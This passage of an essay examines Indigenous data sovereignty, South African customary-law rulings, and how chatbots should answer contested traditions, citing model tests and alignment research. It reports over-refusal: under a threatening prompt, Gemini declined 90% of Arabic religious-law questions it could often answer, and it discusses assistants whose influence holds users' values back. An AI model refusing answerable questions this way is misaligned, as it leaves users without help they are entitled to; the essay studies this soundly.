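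Free, prior and informed consent means that a people agrees without pressure, before the work starts, and after learning what it will involve. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples includes this standard and a right to control one's cultural heritage. The declaration is not a treaty, so countries have to turn it into national law. The United States voted against it and announced its support four years later, but *Speaking Authorship* notes that the country has not adopted it domestically. It is also hard to inform people about uses that don't exist yet. Peter Selmore could have agreed to being recorded on a phonograph in 1890, but not to a machine that learns to produce new Passamaquoddy sentences.

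The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. It was responding to the earlier FAIR principles, which encourage researchers to make scientific data easy to find and reuse. A recorded song can meet the FAIR principles even when the wrong people control it. Universities and funders may adopt CARE, but nobody can sue a company for ignoring it.

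Traditional Knowledge Labels put a community's rules next to a record. A community can state that an item is for a certain season, that only women should see it, or whom to credit. The Library of Congress now displays labels with some of Fewkes's recordings, in wording the Passamaquoddy chose. One is *Ma yut monuwasiw*, "This is not sold." The labels inform readers but have no legal force, and a crawler that skips the catalogue will miss them.

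The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media went further and kept possession of the data. In 2018 it invited people to read Māori sentences aloud and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used recordings like these to build a speech recognition model, released in 2021, that was 92% accurate, according to IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*. Peter-Lucas Jones, one of its leaders, compares data to land and warns that a people without control of its data will be "landless in the digital world, too".

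Te Hiku Media shares data under its Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The licence treats the organisation as the data's guardian, not its owner. Others have to ask before using the data, and any benefit should go back to the people it came from. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the Māori technologist Amber Craig takes a similar view, describing information as a living treasure with its own ancestry and sacred restrictions. Craig fears that companies will take Māori knowledge and sell it back to Māori people as an account of their own ancestors. People at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are considering how to recover data about their land and water and store it on their own land.

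| Tool | What it asks for | Does it bind a company that scrapes the web? |
|---|---|---|
| Free, prior and informed consent | A people's agreement before anyone uses its heritage | Only where national law or a contract requires it |
| CARE principles | Benefit to the people and control by them | No, unless the company signs up to them |
| Traditional Knowledge Labels | Respect for a community's rules about an item | No |
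| Kaitiakitanga Licence | Permission from the guardian and a return of benefits | Yes, if the company accepted the licence to get the data |
| Copyright | Permission from the copyright holder | Often, but with exceptions |

Copyright is the only one of these protections that routinely applies to a company that never asked permission. Even that protection is uncertain, because American courts have disagreed about when training on protected work is fair use. In the European Union, commercial developers may generally mine text they can lawfully access unless the copyright holder has opted out. The copyright in an old field recording often belongs to a museum or a collector, which leaves the decision to opt out with them rather than with the singer's grandchildren.

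A licence also can't protect data that a company finds elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech model it published in 2022, on data that included more than 1,300 hours of audio labelled as Māori, and Te Hiku Media publicly questioned where that audio had come from. For now, the strongest protection is probably to keep recordings off the open web, so that companies can't scrape them and have to ask for them.

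### What UNESCO proposes

In 2025 independent experts convened by UNESCO reported on how AI affects culture. According to ICCSD's *A New Expert Report from UNESCO Explores How AI is Transforming Culture* (2026), they demand that AI serve cultural sovereignty, that governments counter the sameness that algorithms and dominant platforms produce, and that the economy around AI leave room for human creators and stop unfair use of their work. They also advise states to include culture in their national AI strategies, work together across borders and teach people how AI affects culture.

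This is advice to governments, but sovereignty can belong to a state or to a people living in it. Mexico's government and its Mixtec speakers might want different things from an AI model of Mixtec.

UNESCO's office for East Asia followed this with a series of discussions on AI and culture for 2026 and 2027, which CRI (2026) reported would cover cultural rights and heritage protection. A session on 15 October 2026 dealt with AI and living heritage. The questions in its announcement included how AI can document heritage while respecting that it is alive, how bearers took part in designing and governing the applications, and what rules protected their data. Others were whether the applications had helped communities and what limits remained.

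These are good questions, but AIthropology Lab objects that they start from applications already built. People should also be able to decide whether to build one at all. The session's speakers were also a fairly narrow group for a discussion about who takes part, since three of the four were from Chinese universities.

UNESCO's work on data commons comes closer to addressing that earlier decision. A data commons is a shared arrangement in which communities set the conditions for accessing and using their data. On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, brought Indigenous leaders, companies and others together in New York to discuss the idea. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that participants wanted Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of design. A six-month online training programme will support five or six Indigenous-led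 projects.

That is a small start, given that there are more than 476 million Indigenous people in thousands of communities (United Nations, 2026). The meeting created no binding rules, and a company that might want the data helped convene it. A commons could still give a small community a standard contract and someone to help negotiate it, which such communities rarely have.

### The freedom to say no, or not yet

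In May 2026, fifteen activists for Mayan languages met for three days in San Cristóbal de las Casas, in the Mexican state of Chiapas, after attending two online sessions, one on how AI works and one on holding its makers accountable. Rising Voices' *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (2026), by the workshop's organisers, reports that some were curious about using AI in schools or to preserve their languages. They also worried about its effects on children, and about giving their data to systems without knowing what companies do with it.

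Without rejecting AI, they agreed that it was important to pause, despite the feeling that everyone has to adopt it at once, and to understand it before anyone offers training in using it for Mayan languages. In one collective statement, they complained that people had thrown the technology at them and told them to work it out, in places that often lack internet access. They made posters of their conclusions for their own communities, in Ch'ol and two variants of Tsotsil.

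Fifteen activists can't speak for all Mayan people, and they did not claim to. Global Voices reported that an earlier forum in Mexico City, with 47 activists who together spoke more than 20 Indigenous languages, deliberately did not seek a common position. Without one, a village could build a translator while the next village refuses. Communities in parts of Oaxaca already settle such matters in assemblies. AIthropology Lab traces this approach to the thinkers Floriberto Díaz and Jaime Martínez Luna, who used the word *comunalidad* for a way of life based on shared territory, assemblies, service and collective work.

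A community that refuses to share its recordings can keep unpublished knowledge out of a model, but the model will still describe the community using whatever outsiders have written. This limits the value of a right to refuse, because the model's account may then come from the people who know least about the tradition. Some communities may decide to publish a little, such as a correct account of a festival, and keep the rest for people who attend it.

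An individual's consent can also be insufficient when a tradition is shared. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes nine workshops in which artists and cultural practitioners worked with image models, often training them on pictures the participants had collected. At a workshop in London, participants could choose whether their data would be public and help to train future models, which is more choice than most people get. But an embroiderer who agrees to share a motif may be sharing something her neighbours also regard as theirs, without their consent.

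### Whose consent counts?

All these tools assume that a community can give or refuse permission. The heritage scholars Emma Waterton and Laurajane Smith argued in 2010 that professionals tend to use "community" as a comforting word for a group whose members agree, which hides differences in power among them. A developer who needs a signature will look for someone able to give it, such as a chief, a council or an officially recognised master. These people may represent the others well, but they have an interest in which version gets recorded.

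Women can be left out even when outsiders carefully consult the traditional authorities. GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur in the Field of Cultural Rights* (2025) summarises a report to the UN by Alexandra Xanthaki, who holds that post. She wants communities to control their cultural data and choose what to digitise. But she also praised women on Rapa Nui (Easter Island) who opposed attempts to use culture to justify lighter criminal sentences, and asked the island's Council of Elders to affirm publicly that the women's values, too, have shaped today's Rapa Nui culture. An AI company that consulted only the council might have recorded a version of the culture without those values.

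Younger people and those who have moved away are also easy to miss. A Lakota family in Denver may depend on the consortium's dictionary app more than people with fluent neighbours do, but may live hundreds of miles from the council that decides what happens to the app.

Lakota people have been on both sides of the Lakota dispute, though it is often told as a people against an outside organisation. The Standing Rock council banned the consortium and its founders from its land in May 2022, and in October 2024 it approved a resolution to sue for the recordings. In 2023 the consortium's leaders filed a complaint that could have led to Ray Taken Alive and his wife losing their teaching licences. One of the three who filed it, Alex Fire Thunder, was the consortium's executive director at the time and is Oglala Lakota. Nine tribes wrote in support of the Taken Alives, and the state board let them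 keep their licences. The Oglala Sioux Tribe did not write. It had supported the consortium in the past, and three schools on its Pine Ridge Reservation work with the organisation. Most of the consortium's board members are Native.

The two sides spell *Lakota* differently. The consortium's website calls the language *Lakȟótiyapi*, with a mark over the *h*. Myles's *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language* includes a statement in which Ray Taken Alive spells the people's name *Lakxota*. A model trained mostly on the consortium's dictionary would probably use its spellings and might correct a child who learned from Taken Alive. In his statement, he calls for elders to lead, with learners beside them and allies in the back seat, but elders also worked on the dictionary.

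The consortium says that it is working to transfer its language data to archives at Standing Rock and Pine Ridge, and that the tribes will own the data. This would settle the complaint about outside ownership, but not what happens if an AI company asks for the data and one tribe agrees while the other refuses.

### When a community changes its own custom

South African courts have had to decide who may speak for a community and whether it can change its traditions. The country's constitution recognises customary law, the law that traditional communities developed for themselves. Radebe (2025) describes living customary law as the practices, beliefs and norms that develop within communities. It can differ from the customary law recorded in books, so a judge who wants to apply it can't simply look it up.

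The leading case, *Shilubana v Nwamitwa*, was about the chief, or Hosi, of the Valoyi community in Limpopo. For five generations the position had passed through the male line. When Hosi Fofoza Nwamitwa died in 1968, his eldest child, Tinyiko Shilubana, was in her late twenties. Because she was a woman, her uncle Richard became Hosi instead.

In 1996 the royal council unanimously resolved to return the position to Fofoza's line, with his daughter, Ms Shilubana, as the future chief. The council accepted that the Valoyi had not allowed a female heir in the past but stated that "it is now permissible", because the new constitution made women equal to men (quoted in Mmusinyane, 2009, *The Role of Traditional Authorities in Developing Customary Laws*). Ms Shilubana didn't want to replace her uncle Richard yet, so he stayed on. In 1997 he endorsed a resolution appointing her, but he withdrew his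 support in 2001 and died that year. The royal family, the tribal council and other local bodies proclaimed her Hosi. Richard's eldest son, Sidwell Nwamitwa, went to court to stop her inauguration.

He won in both lower courts, which held that custom made him the heir and that the Valoyi authorities had no power to depart from it. In June 2008 the Constitutional Court unanimously overruled both courts. Its test for living customary law works roughly as follows.

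1. The court looks at the community's past practice. If nothing suggests that the practice has changed or is changing, this is enough to establish a rule.
2. It then looks at what the community does now. If there are signs of change, past practice can't settle the matter alone, and the parties should bring evidence of present practice.
3. It weighs the community's freedom to develop its law against the need for legal certainty, the rights that people already hold, and constitutional rights.

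Corruption Watch's *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2022) lists the factors to weigh: the kind of law at stake, how the change affects people's rights, how it came about, and how vulnerable the affected people are.

Past practice among the Valoyi favoured the son, but the authorities had repeatedly chosen the daughter, so present practice favoured her. The change did little harm to legal certainty, since everyone knew who the new chief was. The son had hoped to inherit but had no established right to the position, and the constitutional right to equality supported the daughter. The court also pointed out that if the traditional authorities couldn't make this change, nobody in the community could, and every such reform would have to go through the courts.

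The ruling left most of the custom in place. A Hosi still qualifies by birth rather than election, and Ms Shilubana qualified because her father had been Hosi. The court left the Valoyi to work out how the succession would run after her. She ruled as Hosi N'wamitwa II and died in February 2026, aged 85, according to Limpopo Provincial Government's *South Africa bids farewell to Hosi N’wamitwa II* (2026).

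If someone had asked a chatbot in 2000 whether a woman could lead the Valoyi, it would probably have said no. Five generations of practice supported that answer. Resolutions from 1996 and 1997 contradicted it, but few people outside the community are likely to have read them. The lower courts made much the same mistake, even though they had far better evidence.

### What if the council says no?

In *Shilubana*, the leaders wanted to give women more rights. The test is harder to apply when elders want to keep a rule that some members reject. Constitutionally Speaking's *Victory for woman in developing customary law* (2008) contrasts *Shilubana* with the earlier case of *Bhe*, in which the court itself changed the inheritance rules for the sake of equality. In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama*, the judges disagreed about a man's second marriage. The Mail & Guardian reports that the majority turned a flexible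 principle in Tsonga custom into a firm rule that the first wife must consent. The rule protects first wives, but it also fixes one version of a custom that people had applied in different ways.

People can also dispute who may take part in the decision. Sibisi (2025) describes disputes after the deaths of several South African leaders, including the Zulu king Zwelithini KaBhekuzulu, about who was entitled to help choose the next one. Judges have ways to find out more. In *Mgenge v Mokoena*, as Radebe recounts, the court looked beyond documents such as a marriage certificate and made its own inquiry into the living customary law. An AI developer could do the same by asking women and younger members separately from the council and recording who disagreed.

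The South African test has no legal force in the Dakotas, but its questions help with the Lakota recordings. Past practice favours the consortium, because Standing Rock once welcomed its work, but the tribe's present position weighs against it, since the tribe has banned the consortium and wants the recordings back. Certainty matters to the schools that teach from the consortium's books and to elders who signed agreements. Ray Taken Alive has a strong claim to hear the recordings of his grandmother. On balance, it seems that Standing Rock should control what its elders recorded, but not what Pine Ridge does with its own elders' recordings or which books Pine Ridge's schools use.

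How hard a decision is to undo should also count. A community that withholds a recording from AI companies can release it later, but it can't remove a released recording from the models that have learned from it, so releasing should need broader agreement than withholding. Not recording can be just as final, because the last person who knows a song may die while the council is still debating. But recording and releasing are separate decisions. A tribe could record an elder now, let her grandson listen whenever he likes, and take ten years to decide whether a company may train on her voice.

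## How should an AI system answer when a tradition is contested?

Even after a community has agreed to share what it knows, or a publisher has put a legal encyclopedia online, the developer has to decide what the system tells users when a tradition's followers disagree. The shopkeeper who wonders whether to close up and go to the mosque is a useful test, because what he does in the next ten minutes depends on the answer.

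His question is about the five daily prayers. The Shafi'i, Hanbali and Maliki schools disagree about whether men must pray them together. Most Hanafi scholars call praying together an emphasised practice of the Prophet that comes close to a duty, and some call it a duty. The disagreement doesn't extend to Friday's noon prayer, which all four schools require men to attend. A developer could choose among five policies.

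| Policy | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Give the commonest answer | "Scholars strongly recommend it, but you may pray alone." |
| List the main answers with their holders | "Hanbali scholars consider it a duty for every man. Most Shafi'i scholars consider it a duty for the community, so you may stay away if enough others go. Maliki scholars recommend it. Most Hanafi scholars consider it close to a duty." |
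| Ask which school the user follows | "The schools of law differ on this. Do you follow one of them?" |
| Answer as a named school | "In the Maliki school, scholars recommend it but do not require it." |
| Decline and refer | "I don't give religious rulings. Please ask a scholar or your imam." |

### Five answers for one shopkeeper

The most common answer is the easiest to read. It is probably the one in the table, because the Hanafi school has the most followers by most estimates and the Maliki school reaches a similar result. But a Hanbali shopkeeper who relied on it would skip something his school considers a duty, and he couldn't tell that from the answer.

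The list covers all four schools, so the model has four chances to get a ruling wrong. If it got each ruling right 90% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated, the whole list would be right only 66% of the time. The shopkeeper also has to know which ruling is his, and many Muslims have never had to name their school because they pray the way their parents did.

Asking him which school he follows has the same problem and requires an extra message. A menu of four schools would also leave out Shia and Ibadi users, so an open question is better. Once he has named a school, the AI can give him an answer from that school that he can act on. If nobody has named one and the developer picks a school, he gets that school's view by default, but with a label. The label still helps, because a Hanbali who reads "in the Maliki school" knows to keep looking.

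Declining to answer avoids giving a wrong ruling but leaves the shopkeeper with all the work of finding the right one. That may be fine if there is an imam nearby. It is much worse for someone in a town without a mosque, who may have asked a chatbot for that reason.

A list can also create false balance. Scholars of the Zahiri school, which hardly anyone follows today, held that if a man hears the call to prayer and prays alone without an excuse, his prayer doesn't count. If the chatbot added this as a fifth view without mentioning how few people follow the school, the shopkeeper might worry that years of his prayers were invalid.

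An AI system can fix this by listing only the views that a living community follows. The Ibadi ruling passes this test and belongs in the list, though Ibadis make up only about 1% of Muslims. The Zahiri ruling belongs in an answer about the history of the question, or in a final sentence that explains how few people hold it. Leaving out every view with a small following would also fix the problem, but it is a worse test because it would remove the Ibadi ruling too.

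The list seems the best default for this question because the rulings fit into a few lines. It would work badly for a question about dividing an inheritance, where each school's answer might take a page, so the chatbot should first ask which school to answer from. In either case, once the user has named a school, the chatbot can give that school's answer and mention that others differ.

### How well do models answer as one school?

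Atif and colleagues tested the named-school policy on six models, asking for each Sunni school's ruling in turn. One question was about the funeral prayer for someone who died elsewhere. The Prophet once prayed this prayer for Najashi, a ruler in Africa. Abu Hanifa and Malik considered this a privilege of the Prophet and held that Islamic law does not prescribe the prayer for others. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that the law does prescribe it, and that anyone who calls the prayer a privilege of the Prophet needs evidence.

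| Model | Fully correct, English | Fully correct, Arabic | Best and worst school, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 28% | Hanafi 56%, Maliki 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% | Hanafi 50%, Maliki 34% |
| Fanar 9B | 37% | 28% | Shafi'i 42%, the other three 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 6% | Hanafi 28%, Maliki 18% |
| Allam 7B | 24% | 9% | Hanafi 27%, Shafi'i 21% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 15% | 7% | Hanbali 21%, Maliki 11% |

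Fanar, from Qatar, and Allam, from Saudi Arabia, specialise in Arabic and English, but they too did better in English. In five of the six models, the Maliki school had the lowest English score or tied for it. A Maliki user who named the school would therefore get a less reliable answer than users who named most other schools. Which school a model favours when the user names none is a separate question.

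These scores also show how risky a list is when the model is weak. GPT-4o got the Maliki ruling fully right in English for 37% of the questions, so it could have got all four schools' rulings fully right for at most 37%. If its mistakes had been unrelated across schools, the figure would have been about 4%.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have done much better on multiple-choice questions about the schools. The Arabic figures are also less certain. People checked only a tenth of GPT-4o's grades, and the human graders' agreement with each other was 0.82 in English but only 0.69 in Arabic, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Extra information, even if relevant, could also lower an answer's rating to "partially correct".

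### When a model may say "I don't know"

Jurists have a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has half of knowledge. Atif and colleagues tested whether the three best models could follow it, using 48 questions per language. The basic prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, and threatened it with jail. A stricter prompt added that the user would go to prison for the model's mistakes.

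The warning in the basic prompt prevented wrong answers mostly by making Gemini decline to answer. With this prompt, Gemini declined 90% of the Arabic questions and answered about 9% correctly and 1% incorrectly. In the main test, which had no such warning, 77% of its Arabic answers were at least partly correct.

With the same prompt in English, Gemini declined only 20% of the time and was wrong 40% of the time. (Its reported English figures add up to 105%, so at least one is incorrect.) Gemini was more accurate in English in the main test, but not nearly enough to justify declining so much less often. An Arabic speaker would usually get a referral, while an English speaker asking the same question would usually get a ruling. GPT-4o never declined in English, and about 45% of its answers were wrong.

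The stricter prompt had mixed effects. In Arabic, Gemini still declined 90% of the time and Fanar 84%, while GPT-4o declined 38% and got 30% wrong. In English, Fanar declined only 2 of 48 questions (4%), down from 12 (25%), and gave wrong answers 54% of the time. Threatening a model doesn't seem to reliably make it cautious.

The tests were about ignorance, and disagreement is a different reason to decline. A scholar who knows all four rulings on the funeral prayer wouldn't say "I don't know". He might refuse to choose one for a stranger, but he could explain all four.

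### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent people who disagree.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add limits, for example for safety. This form corresponds to the list.

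A steerable model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as that of a culture, a philosophy or a school of law. This corresponds to the named-school answer. The model can ask the user which perspective to take.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. None of the five policies does this, and it works badly for advice. Suppose 90% of the men in a town are Maliki and 10% are Hanbali. A chatbot that always gave the Maliki ruling would give the wrong school's ruling to 10% of the men. A chatbot that matched the town, choosing the Maliki ruling at random 90% of the time, would give the wrong school's ruling to 10% of the Maliki men and 90% of the Hanbali men, or 18% of all the men. It would keep the Hanbali ruling in circulation, but mostly by giving it to Maliki men. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism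 mainly for simulating a population, such as when researchers try out a survey.

The commonest-answer policy and declining don't match any of the three forms.

Sorensen and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of each form. A badly drawn window can create false balance, so they suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that models were poor at this in 2024. Steering can hide differences within a group if its label is too broad, as "Muslim" would be here. Matching a population means repeating a harmful view in proportion to how many people hold it, and for a general chatbot it isn't clear which population to match.

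Which answers fall inside the window also depends on who is surveyed. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a developer could survey people, group similar answers and keep those above a minimum level of support. With a 5% minimum, a survey of all Muslims would exclude the Ibadi answer, while a survey in Oman would include it.

Later work has concentrated on getting models to produce a range of views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that generate several perspectives and then synthesise them. One earlier system used separate models for different communities and another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trained a single small model to give several views. Merging answers carries the same risk as blending versions of the Bagre, because it can produce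 a ruling that no school gives, such as "Congregational prayer is a fairly important duty".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a new constitution for its Claude models written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. It lists religion among the subjects on which reasonable people disagree, and notes that what is appropriate may vary between regions and cultures. Under it, Claude should by default try to represent multiple perspectives on political and social topics where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Operators may change this default within limits.

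They also allow Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from the context. In their example, a user asks what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot works, and the user can ask about that separately. Similarly, Claude could explain the Maliki ruling without implying that the Maliki school is right. If the practice could cause harm, as with alternative medicine, they want Claude to take more care.

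The constitution discourages Claude from routinely declining to answer. Askell and Carlsmith call it "epistemic cowardice" to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and they don't want Claude to assume that an unhelpful answer is safe. They also worry that a system that talks to so many people could make people's views more alike. But they generally prefer judgment to strict rules, and these passages don't settle what Claude should do when the shopkeeper asks for "the ruling" without naming a school.

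OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the guidance is now based on five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that one of them, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms, and a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person wants.

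The value of agency favours giving the list or asking a question over giving a single answer. The default on social norms is harder to apply to a contested tradition, because people disagree about what the norm is. Using context could save the shopkeeper from naming his school twice, but a system might wrongly guess from a Turkish name that he is Hanafi. If it guesses, it should tell him so, for example by saying "I'm assuming you follow the Hanafi school", so that he can correct it.

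Mowshowitz reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec included rules to take an objective point of view by default and to present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Rulings on which the schools have differed for a thousand years would make better examples.

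### Adding a source, a place and a date

"Some families point the fish east and some west" is accurate, but it doesn't identify the families for the student. A better answer would state who follows each version, where, and when somebody recorded it. For a ruling, it would also give the reason. Both sides of the dispute over the funeral prayer refer to the prayer for Najashi, so citing that event alone wouldn't explain the disagreement to the user.

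Software can do much of this if people prepare the collection first. Someone adding an account of a custom would fill in fields for the place, the date, the person who described it, the person who recorded it and the limits on its use. When a user asks a question, the system would retrieve several accounts with their fields and show more than one if they conflict. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should copy the fields into the answer, because a language model can invent a date.

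The chatbot might tell the student, "A 2026 guide on a Korean news site gives one standard arrangement but also notes that families remember the direction of the fish differently. I have no record from your region." If the chatbot answers from its training alone, it usually can't trace a statement to one source, so it should say it has no source or date to offer.

A publication date can still mislead, because a book from 2026 may describe a ceremony that its author saw in 1970, so the collection needs both years. A label also doesn't make an account representative. An account from a named grandmother in Andong is better evidence than a statement that "Koreans believe" something, but it is still only one person's account.

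Designers of heritage systems have tried other ways of showing time and disagreement. The Kaiping Diaolou are fortified towers in southern China that people built with money from relatives overseas. In *Gen-Diaolou*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a system that connects the towers' past and present with possible futures, so that visitors can explain what changed and why. They tested it with 18 people at a university and then 26 in a museum. The results suggest it may help visitors understand these changes, though the groups were small. A heritage scholar they interviewed had seen AI tools get the towers wrong and insisted on historical accuracy.

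In *From Remembering to Shaping*, Yang, Nah and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of people whose memories differed to build a shared street scene of central Shanghai in virtual reality, using AI-generated objects. The pairs combined their prompts, and sometimes settled a disagreement by moving or resizing an object instead of arguing. One pair turned an unwanted AI-generated building into a sculpture. This seems a good way for two people to talk about a place, but an archive would also need to record whose memory each part came from, because viewers can't tell from the finished street alone.

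### When most people accept a version that harms some

Suppose the student with the Chuseok fish is a daughter, the eldest of three children, and asks who should lead the rite. The usual answer is the eldest son. Many families accept this custom, as do many women, but it excludes her. The chatbot could report the custom, endorse it or challenge it.

The chatbot has reason to report the rule, because she needs to know what her relatives will expect. If it told her that anyone may lead, because its developer prefers equality, she would be unprepared for an argument at the table. That answer would also hide the exclusion from people who want to change it. But reporting a rule can strengthen it, especially if the chatbot gives millions of people the same sentence without mentioning that some people object.

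Supporters of endorsing the custom can argue that it belongs to the families who practise it, and that an AI company has no standing to overrule them. Companies might also judge a small people's customs more harshly than the customs of their own engineers. These are good reasons for restraint, but they don't require a chatbot to approve of the custom. It can explain a rule from within a tradition, as in the tarot example, without calling the rule right. If only the men of a family were asked, their agreement is weak evidence that the family accepts the rule.

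A challenge is most justified when the harm is serious and the people who suffer it have little say. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that systems should take account of how power and institutions shape the views people express, and that they should not surface or act on every preference. Counting opinions would miss this influence, since a view can be common partly because disagreeing is risky. The main objection is that the company would then decide which customs to challenge. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that even members of a single community may disagree, and that combining their values is a problem of social choice, not just of optimisation. Better software can't settle whose values should count or who speaks for a community.

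The best default is to report the tradition along with the views of people who object to it. Members of a tradition often challenge it themselves, so a chatbot can pass on their objections without inventing its own. In 2022 Sungkyunkwan, a leading Confucian institution in South Korea, said families need not put fried food on the holiday table, hoping to ease conflicts over who does the work. In 2023 the country's Supreme Court dropped its rule that the eldest son comes first when heirs can't agree on who presides over ancestral rites. The role now normally goes to the eldest of the closest descendants, man or woman.

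The more serious and permanent the harm, the more directly the chatbot should speak. If a parent asks at what age a community usually cuts its girls, a neutral answer that gives only the age could help injure a child. The chatbot should explain the medical harm and the law even if the parent didn't ask, and it shouldn't help arrange the cutting.

Answering the daughter's question takes much less than that. The chatbot could tell her, "In most families the eldest son leads, and your relatives may expect that. Some families have a daughter lead, and since 2023 the courts no longer put sons first when heirs disagree." She could then raise the question with her relatives before the holiday.

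## How can AI be aligned with values that keep changing?

In 2022 a chatbot could have correctly told the daughter that Korean courts put the eldest son first. By the end of 2023 the same answer was wrong. A developer can correct a fact like that in the next update, but her family's values are harder to follow. They change while the developer is still fitting the system to them, and the system's own answers may contribute to the change.

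### A user, an assistant and changing conditions

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this problem at Google DeepMind. It describes each user of a personal AI assistant with three quantities:

- *V*, the values the user holds now
- *M*, the assistant's picture of those values, which it learns from the user's past behaviour
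- *E*, the values that would best suit the user's present conditions, such as the economy and the norms of the people nearby

Each can be pictured as a point on a line, for example one for how far a person thinks daughters should share in leading the rite. (The full model uses many lines at once.) At every step, *V* and *M* change as follows:

change in *V* = α × (*M* − *V*) + *w* × (*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = λ × (*V* − *M*)

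The number α is how strongly the assistant pulls on the user, *w* is how strongly conditions do, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user. The researchers also include random changes and a pull towards the user's neighbours, but both disappear if there is no noise and the neighbours are identical. They call α "alignment strength" because they assume that an assistant that acts consistently on its picture of a user will earn trust and so have more influence.

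Suppose conditions change at a steady speed *v*. After a while, *E*, *V* and *M* all move at that speed, with fixed gaps between them. *M* can keep up only if *V* is ahead of it by *v*/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by α*v*/λ at every step, and conditions have to pull forward by that much plus *v*. The user's lag behind conditions is then:

lag = *v* × (1 + α/λ) / *w*

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same result, written as (α + λ)*v* / (λ*w*). With *v* at 0.01, *w* at 0.1 and λ at 0.05, a user whom the assistant doesn't influence lags by 0.1, or 10 steps. If α is 0.2, the lag is 0.5, or 50 steps. Other values of α and λ give these results:

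| Assistant's influence (α) | Update rate (λ) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 2.10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | keeps growing |

The lag depends on the ratio of α to λ, so even a weak influence can hold people back if the assistant rarely updates.

In the last row, the assistant's picture stays fixed. It pulls the user back harder the further they move from it, so the user falls further and further behind conditions. The equation for *V* implies that the user's values move at *w* / (*w* + α) times the speed of *E*, or one third of that speed in this example. After 100 steps, conditions have moved by 1 and the user's values by about 0.32.

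### Simulated shocks

The researchers also simulated 1,000 users, each with an assistant, usually for 10,000 steps. Values had 60 dimensions, 40 shared by everyone and 20 specific to a community. As in the equations, users with more influential assistants ended up further from the values that suited their conditions.

In other runs, conditions changed suddenly. Users took longer to recover when their assistants had more influence, and recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After one extreme shock, users with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with an α of 0.5 stayed far behind but kept using their assistants. People in this model judge an assistant only by how well it matches them, so an assistant that shares a user's outdated picture still seems like a good match. The researchers call this a "trust trap".

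"Trap" may be too strong a word. That simulation stopped 120 steps after the shock, and the paper also proves that the effect of any shock eventually fades as long as the assistant keeps updating. With the default settings, the remaining gap would in the long run shrink slowly, halving about every 32 steps at an α of 0.1 and every 89 steps at 0.5.

Two extensions make the lag worse. In one, the user also learns about the world through the assistant, as when a student, instead of visiting other families, asks a chatbot what they do. If half of what the user perceives as current conditions is the assistant's old picture, the lag in the worked example grows from 0.5 to 1.2.

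The other extension lets conditions depend on people. Whether relatives expect a full Chuseok table depends partly on how many families still lay one, so assistants that hold users back also slow the change in what everyone expects. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". Suppose norms follow people's average values at a rate of 0.05 and the other figures stay the same. If the assistants had no influence, norms would change at 67% of the speed that outside pressure alone would produce. With an α of 0.2, they would change at 29% of that speed.

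### One best set of values?

*E* is the weakest part of the model for a living tradition. It assumes that each community has one best set of values at any time, and it counts distance from that set as a loss. But the grandmother and the great-uncle belong to the same community, and neither is worse off for placing the fish differently.

Tomašev and colleagues offer a version in which a person belongs to several communities, but it doesn't solve this problem because it adds up the communities' pulls on that person. If an east-facing family is at +1 and a west-facing family is at −1, someone who belongs equally to both settles at 0, which neither family would accept. A real person would probably point the fish east at one house and west at the other.

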